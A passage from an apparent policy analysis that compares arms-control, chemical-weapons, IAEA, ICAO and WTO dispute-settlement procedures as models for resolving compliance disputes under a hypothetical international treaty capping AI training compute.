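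Another dispute was over the word "its" in the missile treaty, which required each side to eliminate "its" shorter-range missiles. In 1990 the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had 72 SS-23s, a type the Soviet Union had promised to destroy. The Soviet Union replied that it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. Hafemeister notes that American negotiators had not asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles that West Germany owned. The United States found a probable violation and accused the Soviet Union of negotiating in bad faith, but no neutral body ever decided whether "its" covered the transferred missiles. An AI treaty could produce the same argument if A gave an ally a copy of a restricted model shortly before signing.

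A commission also depends on both governments attending. In January 2023 the United States reported that Russia had not attended a meeting of the commission for New START, the last treaty in the series, since October 2021. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors and an Executive Council of 41 governments. Under Article IX, a member with doubts about another can first ask it for clarification, and the other must reply within 10 days. The member can also send the request through the Council. If the reply is inadequate, the Council may ask the Director-General to set up a group of experts to examine the available information. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the member can request a special session of the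 Conference, in which all the parties sit.

The deadline ensures that a state replies, but the reply may not be useful. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members formally asked Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia responded with questions of its own, which left the requesting governments no better informed.

Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Settlement of Disputes*, covers disputes over the treaty's interpretation or application. It requires the governments concerned to consult each other and choose a peaceful method of settlement. They can go to the ICJ only by mutual consent. The Council may offer to help, urge them to start a procedure and recommend a time limit. With authorization from the UN General Assembly, the Council or the Conference may also ask the ICJ for a non-binding advisory opinion on a legal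 question. Drafters of an AI agreement could copy this advisory procedure for questions such as whether synthetic data counts as training, because the accused government could not prevent the opinion by refusing consent, though it could still try to persuade other governments to vote against requesting one.

Article XIV does not affect the separate procedures for investigating and punishing violations. Under Article IX, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in that decision. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine of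 them abstain.

If Scher and colleagues had kept this rule for their two-member Council instead of requiring consensus, one member's request to inspect the other would always go ahead, because nobody eligible to vote would be left to stop it. That would protect B from A's veto but also expose both countries to requests whose real purpose was commercial espionage.

The right to inspect also does not give inspectors access to everything. The inspected state can keep the team outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after it arrives in the country. To protect secrets, the state may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers, although it must then make every reasonable effort to address the compliance concern in another way. These precautions may be tolerable when inspectors can take chemical samples. In a data center, however, logging off the computers could hide the only useful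 evidence, and four and a half days is enough time to copy a model elsewhere and delete the records.

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States has accused Russia, Iran and Syria of violating the convention without using the procedure against any of them. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the convention's inspectors to test samples in England and did not ask to inspect a site in Russia.

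Governments have several reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. A request must identify a location, and choosing the right one may reveal an intelligence source. If the accused state has already moved the evidence, an inspection that finds nothing will strengthen its denial. The accused can also retaliate by demanding access to one of the accuser's own sensitive sites, and the Council can consider making the accuser pay if it abused the right to inspect. As the years pass without an inspection, a request becomes a more serious diplomatic step. The procedure may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can tell how many. A drafter who wanted governments to use it could require a few inspections every year, so that a request would no longer be a public accusation.

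In Syria, the members investigated chemical attacks by other means. A fact-finding mission began work in 2014, and in 2018 the Conference voted to let the organization identify those responsible. In April 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and take other corrective steps. The decision received 29 votes, one more than the required two thirds of all Council members.

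Syria did not comply. Article XII allows the Conference to suspend the rights and privileges of a member that fails to correct a problem, recommend collective measures in serious cases, and refer particularly grave cases to the Security Council and the General Assembly. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The members acted on the investigators' detailed conclusion, but they did so four years after the attacks, and the immediate penalty was mainly the loss of a vote.

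### The IAEA Board and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has a more direct route to a compliance finding. Its inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors. Wasil and colleagues explain that the Board has 35 member countries, 13 of which hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, if the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the country to correct it and must report the matter to the Security Council. The Board normally decides by a simple majority of votes cast, not counting abstentions.

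The Board has twice found Iran in non-compliance. The first finding, in September 2005, followed three years of revelations about undeclared nuclear work and passed by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China abstained. The second, on 12 June 2025, came in a dispute over nuclear material at undeclared sites and passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against.

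On the usual reading, Iran could not have appealed either finding to arbitrators under its safeguards agreement. The agreement follows INFCIRC/153, a model the IAEA published in 1972. Under paragraph 22 of the model, the country and the agency each choose one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If either side fails to appoint someone within 30 days, the other can ask the President of the ICJ to do it. The tribunal's decisions are binding. But paragraph 22 excludes disputes about a Board finding under paragraph 19 or any action that follows from it.

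The Board based the 2005 finding on Article XII.C of the Statute, so Iran might have argued that the exclusion covered only findings under paragraph 19. No arbitration has settled the point. Drafters who want to keep compliance findings away from arbitrators should exclude all such findings by the council, whatever article it relies on. If they want to limit the council's power, they could instead let arbitrators review whether it followed the correct procedure, even if the arbitrators could not reconsider the evidence.

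Paragraph 19 also provides a useful test for an AI treaty. The Board can report a country if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even without finding that the country diverted material. It must first consider how much assurance inspections have provided and give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. If A refused to release its logs, an AI council with the same power could report that it was unable to verify compliance, without deciding that A had exceeded the cap. Reagan's officials also could not verify compliance, but they called this a likely violation. The two findings would be harder to confuse if a treaty separated inability to verify from violation.

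### Governments as judges

| | US-Soviet commissions | Chemical weapons council | IAEA Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the facts? | Each government | International inspectors | International inspectors |
| What does a finding require? | Both governments' agreement | 28 of 41 votes | More votes for than against |
| Can the accused block it alone? | Yes | No | No |
| Can judges review it? | No | Only if both sides agree to use the ICJ | Arbitration clause excludes findings |

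A council can act quickly once it has a report and enough votes, but the investigation beforehand can take years. The IAEA Board voted in June 2025, less than two weeks after receiving the Director General's report on Iran, although its inspectors had been asking about the undeclared sites since 2019. The ICJ's two judgments on disputed science each took almost four years, and the chemical weapons organization took as long to investigate and impose a penalty in the Syrian case.

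Political backing is a stronger advantage. The governments that vote for a finding are often the ones that would have to impose sanctions, and they are more likely to act on a conclusion they reached themselves. In February 2006 the IAEA Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favor, and the Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions that December. By 2025 that consensus had ended, and UN sanctions returned that September over Russian and Chinese objections.

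The drawback is that members can vote for reasons unrelated to the evidence. India was negotiating a nuclear cooperation deal with the United States when the Board was considering Iran's case. In January 2006 the US ambassador in Delhi publicly warned that the deal would probably fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India voted with the United States. It might have done so anyway, but a judge whose government had received such a warning would have to withdraw from the case.

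Political discretion can also lead to different results in similar cases. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without telling the IAEA. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find non-compliance. South Korea's experiments were tiny, and it cooperated with the inspectors, whereas Iran had concealed a much larger program for nearly two decades. Those differences could justify different consequences, but they explain less clearly why only Iran's failure to report counted as non-compliance. The Board had no duty to write a judgment reconciling the two cases.

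An AI council would probably have even more conflicts of interest. A member might have companies that compete with A's, or it might depend on A's chips or host A's data centers. If the council reserved seats for countries with advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for those with advanced nuclear industries, the members best able to understand the evidence would often have the most to gain or lose from the ruling.

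The voting rule would then matter a great deal. If the IAEA had required the votes of two thirds of all its Board members, as the chemical weapons council does, each finding against Iran would have needed 24 votes, and both would have failed. Requiring more than a simple majority gives a decision more authority and makes it harder for the accused to dismiss as the work of a bloc, but it also lets a smaller group of allies prevent the decision.

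International inspectors reduce this problem because they can report their findings whether or not the council acts. The investigators' conclusion about Syria stayed on the record even though Syria's allies could vote against it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had no such inspectors. If it had provided for even one neutral team to measure a test in Kazakhstan in 1976, Washington and Moscow might have avoided most of their argument over the site correction.

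## The ICAO Council as a judge between states

A council of governments also runs the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. Unlike with the chemical weapons council or the IAEA Board, a treaty requires this council to decide legal disputes between members, and the losing side can appeal to the ICJ. The United States and China are among ICAO's 193 members, so both already belong to a treaty that lets another state bring a case against them without their further consent.

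### Articles 84 to 88

The rules are in Chapter XVIII of the Chicago Convention of 1944, which ICAO reproduces in full. Under Article 84, if negotiation cannot settle a disagreement over the interpretation or application of the convention or its annexes, any state concerned may ask the Council to decide it. The Council consists of 36 governments elected by ICAO's Assembly, and none of them may vote on a dispute to which it is a party. Either side can appeal to the ICJ or to a tribunal they both accept, and must notify the Council within 60 days. (The article names the ICJ's predecessor, but the ICJ has inherited its role.)

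Article 85 covers states that have not accepted the court's Statute. If the parties cannot agree on a tribunal, each names an arbitrator, and the arbitrators choose an umpire. If a state does not name an arbitrator within three months, the President of the Council chooses one for it from a standing list. A state therefore cannot block the appeal by doing nothing, whereas A might block a conciliation commission that way under the ozone convention.

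The remaining articles are much harsher on airlines than on governments. If the Council decides that an international airline is breaking the convention, the decision normally stays in force during an appeal, while an appeal suspends any other Council decision. Once the decision is final, every member must close its airspace to an airline that does not conform to it, a ban few international airlines could survive. A state in default loses its votes in the Assembly and the Council, which a large country could probably tolerate.

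An AI treaty could make the same distinction. If A's company exceeded the compute cap, the treaty could require every member to deny it chips, cloud computing and customers, and the ban could continue while A appealed. That would put pressure on the company even if A's government did nothing. It would work less well against a company that sold mainly at home and already had its chips, and hardly at all against a government laboratory.

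### Three cases

Governments have rarely used the procedure. India brought the first case in 1952 over Pakistan's restrictions on flights, according to The Diplomat's *The Legal Battle for Air Superiority* (2019). Three later cases show most of the Council's powers and limits.

| Complaint | Council | ICJ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan against India, March 1971 | Accepted jurisdiction, July 1971 | Rejected India's appeal 14–2, August 1972 | The parties dropped the case in 1976 |
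| Qatar against four neighbors, October 2017 | Rejected their objections 23–4, with 6 abstentions, June 2018 | Rejected their appeal unanimously, July 2020 | Political settlement, January 2021 |
| Australia and the Netherlands against Russia, March 2022 | Found a violation, May 2025 | Russia appealed, September 2025 | Pending in early December 2026 |

The 1971 case began after hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore. India stopped Pakistani aircraft from crossing its territory, which cut the direct route between West Pakistan and East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. When Pakistan complained to the Council, India replied that the convention was no longer operating between the two countries, so there was nothing for the Council to interpret or apply. In *Case Concerning the Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (1972), the ICJ accepted India's right to appeal by 13 votes to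 3 but ruled against it. The court held that a state cannot escape a treaty's dispute clause simply by declaring the treaty suspended. State A might try the same defense by announcing that State B's earlier conduct had released it from the compute cap.

Qatar's dispute started on 5 June 2017, when Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cut diplomatic relations and closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar first asked the Council to help in its ordinary role as the manager of civil aviation. According to the ICJ's *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2020), a special session on 31 July focused on contingency arrangements for flights over the high seas and left aside the legality of the closures. The Council took up the practical problem within eight weeks, but the legal case Qatar filed in October was still about jurisdiction almost three years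 later.

One of the neighbors' objections was that Qatar had not tried to negotiate. The ICJ held that Article 84 requires a genuine attempt to negotiate. A state can make that attempt through an international organization, and can stop once there is no reasonable probability of success. Qatar met the requirement by raising the closures at ICAO while the other governments were refusing to talk. Under the same rule, B could satisfy a negotiation requirement by raising its complaint at the AI agency, without waiting for A to agree to a meeting.

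The judgment only allowed Qatar's case to continue. Less than six months later, the five governments settled their wider dispute with a declaration at Al-Ula in Saudi Arabia, and the Council never ruled on the closures. The process is slow partly because states can appeal over jurisdiction before the Council decides the merits, which gives a respondent two chances to go to the ICJ. An AI treaty could allow only one appeal, at the end, but its council would then sometimes spend years on a case it had no power to hear.

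### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands took Russia to the Council in March 2022. Russia contested the Council's jurisdiction, lost, and withdrew from the proceedings in 2024, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia appeals UN court ruling over MH17* (2025). The Council continued without Russia and found on 12 May 2025 that it had violated Article 3 bis, under which states must "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". ICAO announced that this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states, but its announcement did not include the vote.

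Russia appealed on 18 September 2025. It argues that Article 3 bis does not apply in armed conflict, and that Article 89 preserves states' freedom of action in war. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, quotes the Council's answer that a state does not violate Article 3 bis if its use of force complies with the UN Charter or its operations in armed conflict comply with humanitarian law. Pezzano would go further and deny Article 89 to any state that started the war. He concedes that this would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has found that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. An AI treaty with an exception for war or national security would invite the same argument, so it should specify who decides whether the exception applies.

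Russia also objects to the evidence. The Council relied on a criminal investigation by several countries, including the Netherlands, and on a report by the Dutch Safety Board. The Netherlands was also one of the two complainants. An AI council would face a similar objection if most of its evidence came from B's intelligence services.

The ICJ has never reviewed the Council's findings of fact, because the earlier appeals concerned only jurisdiction. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, expects the judges to check whether the decision was correct in fact and law, but to defer somewhat to the Council on whether the investigators' reports were reliable. Too much deference would leave Russia's complaint about those reports largely unexamined, but if the judges reconsidered the whole case from the beginning, the three years of proceedings in Montreal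 would have settled little.

The appeal was still pending in early December 2026. In June, the head of the Russian foreign ministry's legal department said that Russia would soon file its main written argument and that the Netherlands and Australia would then respond before any hearing (РИА Новости, *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17*, 2026). On 5 November, the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that the case had reached the merits and that the Council's decision was frozen (ПРАЙМ, *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, 2026). Article 86 supports her claim that the decision is frozen, since the decision does not concern an airline.

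The finding has some political value even while it has no legal effect. In September, the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine called it a major step towards accountability (Government.nl, *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States*, 2026). If Russia loses the appeal and then defaults, Article 88 would have little effect on it. Russia failed to win a seat on the Council in September 2025 (Hayes, *Russia Doesn’t Retain Seat on ICAO Council*, 2025), so for now it could lose only its Assembly vote.

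### Diplomats as judges

Critics of the Council usually object first that its members represent governments. Judge Gevorgian pointed out in the Qatar case that they act on instructions, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020). The Court accepted that Article 84 does not make the Council a judicial institution in the proper sense.

The Council's political work can also overlap with its cases. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have a complaint before it over a Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in January 2020. Iran appealed to the ICJ in April 2025, disputing the Council's jurisdiction. On 31 March 2026 the Council condemned Iran for violating the airspace of seven other states, according to Asian Aviation's *ICAO Council condemns Iran for airspace violations* (2026). The condemnation concerned different events and may have been justified, but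 a judge who had publicly condemned one of the parties would expect to be asked to step aside.

Article 84 excludes the parties from the vote, which removes only the most obvious conflict of interest. It would not have stopped Malaysia from voting on MH17, because Malaysia was not a complainant, even though its national airline lost the aircraft and it took part in the criminal investigation.

Qatar's neighbors complained that the Council voted without deliberating, gave no reasons, and held a secret ballot although they had asked for an open one. They also objected that the four of them together got only as much speaking time as Qatar. Qatar replied that the Council's rules allow secret ballots, and that a body voting in secret will naturally not debate openly or give reasons.

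Secret ballots can protect members from outside pressure. Washington would have found it harder to enforce its warning to India over the IAEA vote on Iran if it could not see India's ballot. But secrecy also protects a delegate who trades a vote for a favor. An AI council could vote in secret and still publish reasons, as long as its members approved the text. In the MH17 case, the ICAO Council issued its formal decision with reasons seven weeks after the vote. Reasons written afterwards may not be the ones that persuaded the members, but they give the losing state something specific to challenge.

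The lack of reasons in the Council's decision mattered little to the ICJ in Qatar's case, because jurisdiction was an objective question of law that the judges could answer themselves. The court found that the procedure had not fundamentally prejudiced a fair process, but added that reasons of law and fact would help it in future appeals. Such reasons would be essential in a compute dispute. If an AI council found that A's company had used 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations without explaining which utilization rate or counting rule it had applied, an appeal court could not tell how the council had reached that figure.

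According to ICAO, its working group on the dispute rules had met eight times by September 2023 and had studied the practice of other international courts.

The Council needs 19 votes to make a decision, a majority of all 36 members, even when some of them cannot vote. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. In Qatar's case 33 members could vote, and the neighbors argued that 17 votes should have been enough to uphold their objections. They received only four, so they would have lost under either rule. In a larger dispute, the 19-vote requirement could make a decision impossible. If 18 Council members were parties to a case like Russia's complaint over Western aviation sanctions, the other 18 could not reach 19 votes even if they all agreed.

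The Council has ruled on the merits only once in eight decades, partly because governments have settled some disputes. In 2016 Brazil brought a case against the United States over a mid-air collision ten years earlier. The two governments then negotiated, and in 2020 the Council was still receiving progress reports and encouraging them to finish, according to ICAO's *Settlement of differences*. Filing a case can evidently give governments a reason to negotiate. But ICAO provides drafters with little evidence of whether a powerful state would obey an adverse ruling from such a council, because the only ruling on the merits is under appeal.

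### Disputes about more than aviation

Qatar's neighbors had a more fundamental objection. They said the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism and interference in their affairs. In their view, closing their airspace was a lawful countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that is permitted in response to another state's breach. To judge the closures, the Council would have to judge those accusations too, and they argued that an aviation body had neither the expertise nor its members' consent to rule on them.

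The ICJ rejected this. It reasoned that a legal dispute between states is often part of a larger political quarrel, and that the body responsible for the legal dispute keeps its jurisdiction even then. A state also cannot remove jurisdiction by raising a defense. Otherwise, as the Court had observed in 1972, "parties would be in a position themselves to control that competence". The Council may therefore consider matters outside aviation, but only as far as necessary to decide a dispute about the convention.

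The Court's answer is convincing on jurisdiction, since any respondent could otherwise escape the Council's jurisdiction by describing its conduct as a countermeasure. It is weaker on the Council's ability to judge such a defense, because the Court did not explain how 36 aviation delegates would weigh evidence about terrorism. Gevorgian thought the Court had gone too far, because states had agreed to let the Council decide only aviation disputes. Judge ad hoc Berman, whom the four neighbors had chosen, agreed that their appeal had to fail but cast the only vote against declaring that the Council had "jurisdiction". In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Berman* (2020), he regretted that the Court had missed a chance to clarify what Article 84 empowers the Council to do.

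An AI council would face this problem early. State A might admit that its company exceeded the cap but call the training run a countermeasure against State B for restricting chip exports or stealing model weights. Under the ICJ's approach, the council could hear the case and would have to consider the defense. A treaty could avoid that by ruling out countermeasures as an excuse for exceeding the cap, or by sending the defense to a court and leaving the council to decide only whether the run exceeded the cap.

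### How ICAO's safety audits differ

AI proposals that cite ICAO usually refer to its safety audits. The auditors check whether a government has the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise its own airlines and airports. ICAO publishes results, and the government is supposed to correct any problems the auditors found. Other countries may consider a bad result when deciding whether to admit that country's airlines. The certification scheme that Robert Trager and others proposed is close to this model.

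An audit does not need a complainant and does not settle whether one state has wronged another. Auditors might report that A's AI regulator had three inspectors and had never examined a developer's logs, but they would not determine whether A's company exceeded the cap in March. If A argued in a later case that the company had hidden the run, B could still point out that auditors had warned A about its supervision two years earlier. Audits are also less accusatory than challenge inspections because they cover every state on a schedule. But a treaty that adopted only the audits would have nobody to decide B's complaint.

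### A similar council for AI

The main attraction of this model for an AI treaty is that, by joining, a state would consent to both the council's decisions and review by the ICJ. The United States and China could therefore accept the ICJ's jurisdiction without filing standing declarations. Foysal notes that the Chicago Convention is the only treaty in force that gives the ICJ this appellate role, so an AI agreement with the same arrangement would be unusual. Governments may have tolerated the Convention's arrangement for so long because it almost never produced a ruling.

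A council that already ran the AI agency would also have technical staff, and it could arrange urgent practical measures while a legal case continued. If the treaty put the rules for counting compute in an annex, a clause like Article 84 would automatically cover disputes about them. But ICAO's Council also adopts the annexes it interprets. An AI council with both powers could change the rule on synthetic data while a case about it was pending, unless the treaty required it to apply the rule in force on the day of the run.

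The comparison is weakest on who would vote. Nearly every ICAO member has airports, airlines and airspace that foreign aircraft cross, so a government that adopts a strict interpretation of the convention against another state knows that the same interpretation may later be applied to it. Only a handful of countries have advanced AI developers, and the leading companies are mostly American or Chinese. Most members of an AI council would never have to defend a large training run, so a strict interpretation would not directly restrict them. The United States and China might see little reason to accept judgment from governments that bear none of the burden. Those governments might be less biased towards developers, but many would depend on American or Chinese chips, models or investment, and would have to consider how the losing country might respond.

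Excluding the parties from the vote would also remove much of the expertise. In a case between the United States and China, the two governments best able to read the training logs could argue but not vote. The voters would need help from technical staff who did not take instructions from either government. Scher and colleagues' original two-member Council would have no one left to vote.

Under ICAO's voting rules, an AI council with 15 members, as in the If Anyone Builds It draft, would need eight votes to decide a case. If A and B were both members, only the other 13 governments could vote, and six abstentions would defeat B's complaint. If four more members joined the complaint, only nine could vote, and two abstentions would defeat it. B's allies would therefore help more by staying out of the case. A drafter can remove that incentive by requiring a majority of the members entitled to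 vote, with a minimum number of votes so that three or four governments cannot decide for everyone.

Diplomats on such a council would still have to decide how many operations a computer performed. The treaty could instead give that question to independent specialists and let the council decide how to respond to their findings.

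## WTO panels and the loss of the appeal stage

In the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments formally decide trade disputes, but independent adjudicators write the decisions. Three panelists, who may not take instructions from any government, hear the case and report to the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits. The members then adopt the report almost automatically. Either side may first appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven, but that body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, so a state that loses before a panel can usually keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

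### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) sets out the procedure. The complaining state must first request consultations. If these fail within 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases, it can request a panel. The respondent can block the request at the first meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body, but at the next one the panel goes ahead unless the members decide by consensus to stop it, a rule called reverse consensus. The respondent has almost no chance of blocking the panel a second time, because the complainant would have to join the consensus against its own case.

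A respondent also cannot stall by refusing to agree on panelists. After 20 days, either side can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. Citizens of the disputing states cannot serve unless both sides agree. The panel takes written arguments, normally holds two hearings and sends the parties an interim report for comment before it issues the final one. An appeal could concern only questions of law. The members adopt the panel's report, or the report on appeal, by reverse consensus.

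A state that loses must bring its measure into line with the rules. If it cannot do so immediately, it gets a "reasonable period", which an arbitrator sets if the parties cannot agree. If it still does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Reverse consensus also applies to this request, but the loser can have an arbitrator check that the retaliation is no greater than the harm.

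These stages take much longer than the drafters intended. *Trade Justice Delayed Is Trade Justice Denied* (Bacchus and Lester, 2019) compares the deadlines with actual cases.

| Stage | Official limit | Early cases | Later cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, from establishment to published report | 9 months | 226 to 455 days | 365 to 1,117 days |
| Appeal | 60 days, or 90 at most | 57 to 114 days | 117 to 170 days |
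| Time to comply, if an arbitrator sets it | 15 months as a guideline | 11.5 months on average | (same average) |

The early cases are the first ten of each kind. The later panels are the ten most recent as of November 2019, and the later appeals are ten that began in or after January 2015, before the Appellate Body ran short of members. The average length of panel proceedings depends on the period. A WTO brochure with data to the end of 2014 gives about 14 months for recent proceedings, while slides from the WTO Chairs Programme (2024) give an average of around 11 months.

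In a dispute over American duties on South Korean washing machines, almost four years and four months passed between the request for consultations and the end of the compliance period. Bacchus and Lester call such delays a "free pass" to break the rules, because the respondent can keep its measure in place throughout.

Even if everyone met the official deadlines, an appealed case could take more than two and a half years to reach retaliation: two months of consultations, a year for the panel and appeal, 15 months for compliance and two months of arbitration. In urgent cases the panel should aim to report to the parties within three months, which is far longer than the two-week training run in the dispute between A and B.

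WTO remedies would also fit an AI treaty badly. WTO rulings require only future compliance, which works for a tariff because the government can repeal it. A training run may be over before B even complains, so a treaty would have to specify what A must do with the finished model, such as sealing or deleting it. Retaliation would fit even worse. At the WTO, the winner can suspend obligations equivalent to the harm it has suffered. If an AI treaty copied that rule literally, B's remedy might be permission to exceed the compute cap itself. Restrictions on trade with A would make more sense, but an arbitrator would have no obvious way to calculate the monetary value of the harm from an excessive run.

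Retaliation also works poorly for small states. After Antigua won a case against the United States about online gambling, arbitrators in 2007 allowed it to suspend up to $21 million a year in obligations to the US. That was too little to put much pressure on the US. In an AI treaty, the other members could act together against a state that refused to comply, as all ICAO members must against an airline that does not comply.

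The WTO's Article 23 would be an especially useful rule for an AI agreement. It prohibits members from deciding for themselves that another member has broken the rules and retaliating on that basis. They must go through the dispute procedure first. Scher and colleagues' draft has no such rule for its Protective Actions.

Reverse consensus would be a fair way around the veto in their two-member Council only if someone independent examined each complaint first. Otherwise, A and B would each win every case they brought, since a complaint by B against A would be adopted unless B itself agreed to drop it.

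### How panels handle disputed science

WTO panelists are usually trade specialists, and many have been diplomats. In a scientific dispute they can consult experts individually or ask a group of them for an advisory report. Article 11 of the dispute rules requires panels to make "an objective assessment of the facts". A long dispute over beef produced the most detailed rulings on what that means.

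The European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a government may choose stricter protection than international standards provide, but it must base its measure on a risk assessment. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the Appellate Body ruled against the ban. The EC's studies suggested that the hormones could cause cancer but did not examine the specific risk from residues in meat. The EC kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States and Canada retaliated with tariffs.

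The EC then commissioned 17 studies, adopted a new directive in 2003 and announced that it had complied. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept their tariffs, so the EC brought a case against them. In that case, *United States – Continued Suspension* (WTO, 2008), the Appellate Body found serious errors in both the panel's choice of experts and its use of them.

The panel had struggled to find experts. International organizations and the parties suggested 71 people, of whom 35 were available and supplied the information the panel needed. All but one of the candidates drew an objection from at least one party. The panel chose six. Two of them, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had helped evaluate the same hormones for JECFA, a joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies. Boisseau chaired its 1999 session, where Boobis was one of two rapporteurs. The EC's new risk assessment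 directly challenged JECFA's conclusions.

The panel thought Boisseau's and Boobis's experience made them more useful, and pointed out that scientists often review work that contradicts their own. The Appellate Body disagreed because the panel had asked both men to judge a risk assessment that rejected their own earlier work, which they would naturally be inclined to defend. They also had a great deal of influence. Boisseau answered 59 of the panel's 62 written questions and Boobis 45, while no other expert answered more than 31. The Appellate Body did not object to experts with strong opinions, and it dismissed a complaint about Boobis's funding from drug companies because nobody had shown a link to makers of veterinary drugs or these hormones.

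The test is whether there is an objective basis for justifiable doubts about an expert's independence or impartiality. The Appellate Body held that there was such a basis for these two experts, and that consulting them had compromised the panel's own independence. Canada had warned that excluding such experts would leave too few specialists. The Appellate Body acknowledged this difficulty but held that it could not override the EC's right to a fair hearing.

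The panel's second error was to look for the best science. It surveyed the six experts and generally followed the majority, or whichever opinion seemed most specific and best supported. The Appellate Body explained that a government performs the risk assessment and a panel only reviews it. The panel should have asked four questions:

- What scientific basis did the government rely on?
- Did that basis come from a respected and qualified source, with the necessary rigor, even if most scientists disagreed?
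- Was the reasoning coherent, and did the evidence support the conclusions?
- Did the results justify the measure?

The EC argued that no safe dose of the hormone oestradiol could be established because it can damage DNA. Vincent Cogliano, an expert, told the panel that the evidence proved neither the EC's view nor the American and Canadian one, and that each side was making a different assumption. Under the Appellate Body's test, the panel had to consider whether his answer showed some respectable support for the EC's view. The panel quoted him but never explained how his answer was consistent with its conclusion against the EC.

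The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings on the science. But it couldn't settle whether the ban was lawful because too many facts remained in dispute, and it had no power to send the case back to a panel. The WTO (2008) reported that members adopted the rulings in November 2008 while the sanctions on European exports continued. The next year, the United States and the EC reached a provisional settlement that gave more hormone-free beef access to the European market. An AI treaty with an appeal stage should let the appeal judges return a case to the panel for further fact-finding, or a single error by the panel could leave the parties without an answer after years of litigation.

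### An AI safety case before a panel

A WTO-style panel reviewing the safety case that A's company filed would identify the company's tests, check that competent people had designed and run them, and decide whether the results supported the company's conclusion. It would not rerun the tests or ask its experts whether they would have approved the model. Like the ICJ in the whaling case, it would review the reasoning it was given without substituting its own.

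The shortage of independent AI specialists would be a problem here too. Someone who helped design the disputed test would be in much the same position as Boisseau and Boobis, and so might someone from an evaluation group that had publicly endorsed the safety case. They could still explain how they tested the model, as witnesses whom both sides can question, while other experts judge whether the tests were good enough. A treaty could also create a list of experts who have already disclosed their interests, so that the search doesn't have to start after a dispute breaks out.

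The 1998 ruling on specific risks would help B. General evidence that models of a certain size have been safe would not be enough if the company had not examined this particular model with the tools its users would have. But the tolerance for minority opinions would help A. If five of the panel's six experts thought a trial with 12 volunteers was too small and one gave a respectable scientific argument that it was sufficient, A might win.

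In the hormones case, that tolerance protected a government that wanted to be more cautious than its trading partners, but in A's case it would protect a government that wanted to take a risk that might harm people in B. The legal test therefore cannot simply carry over. *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)*, a study of the WTO's rulings on food safety and plant health, argues that the rulings never gave a strong normative rationale for their standard of review. Drafters of an AI treaty would need one because they have to decide whom the deference should protect.

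The treaty could use two standards. If a country banned a foreign model as too dangerous, a panel could apply the WTO test and accept a respectable minority view that supported the ban. If a country authorized a training run above the cap, its safety case would have to answer every serious objection from a qualified source, even if it was a minority view. Both standards would favor caution, but they would also give rivals more ways to obstruct a useful model, so the treaty would need to let the panel dismiss weak objections quickly.

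### Appeals into the void

Reverse consensus protects most of the WTO procedure from obstruction, but it does not cover appointments to the Appellate Body. Members appoint its judges by ordinary consensus, so a single objection can block an appointment. The United States complained for years that the judges exceeded their powers, treated their own rulings as precedents and missed the 90-day deadline. In 2017 it began blocking appointments systematically. Each appeal needs three judges, and on 11 December 2019 only one was left.

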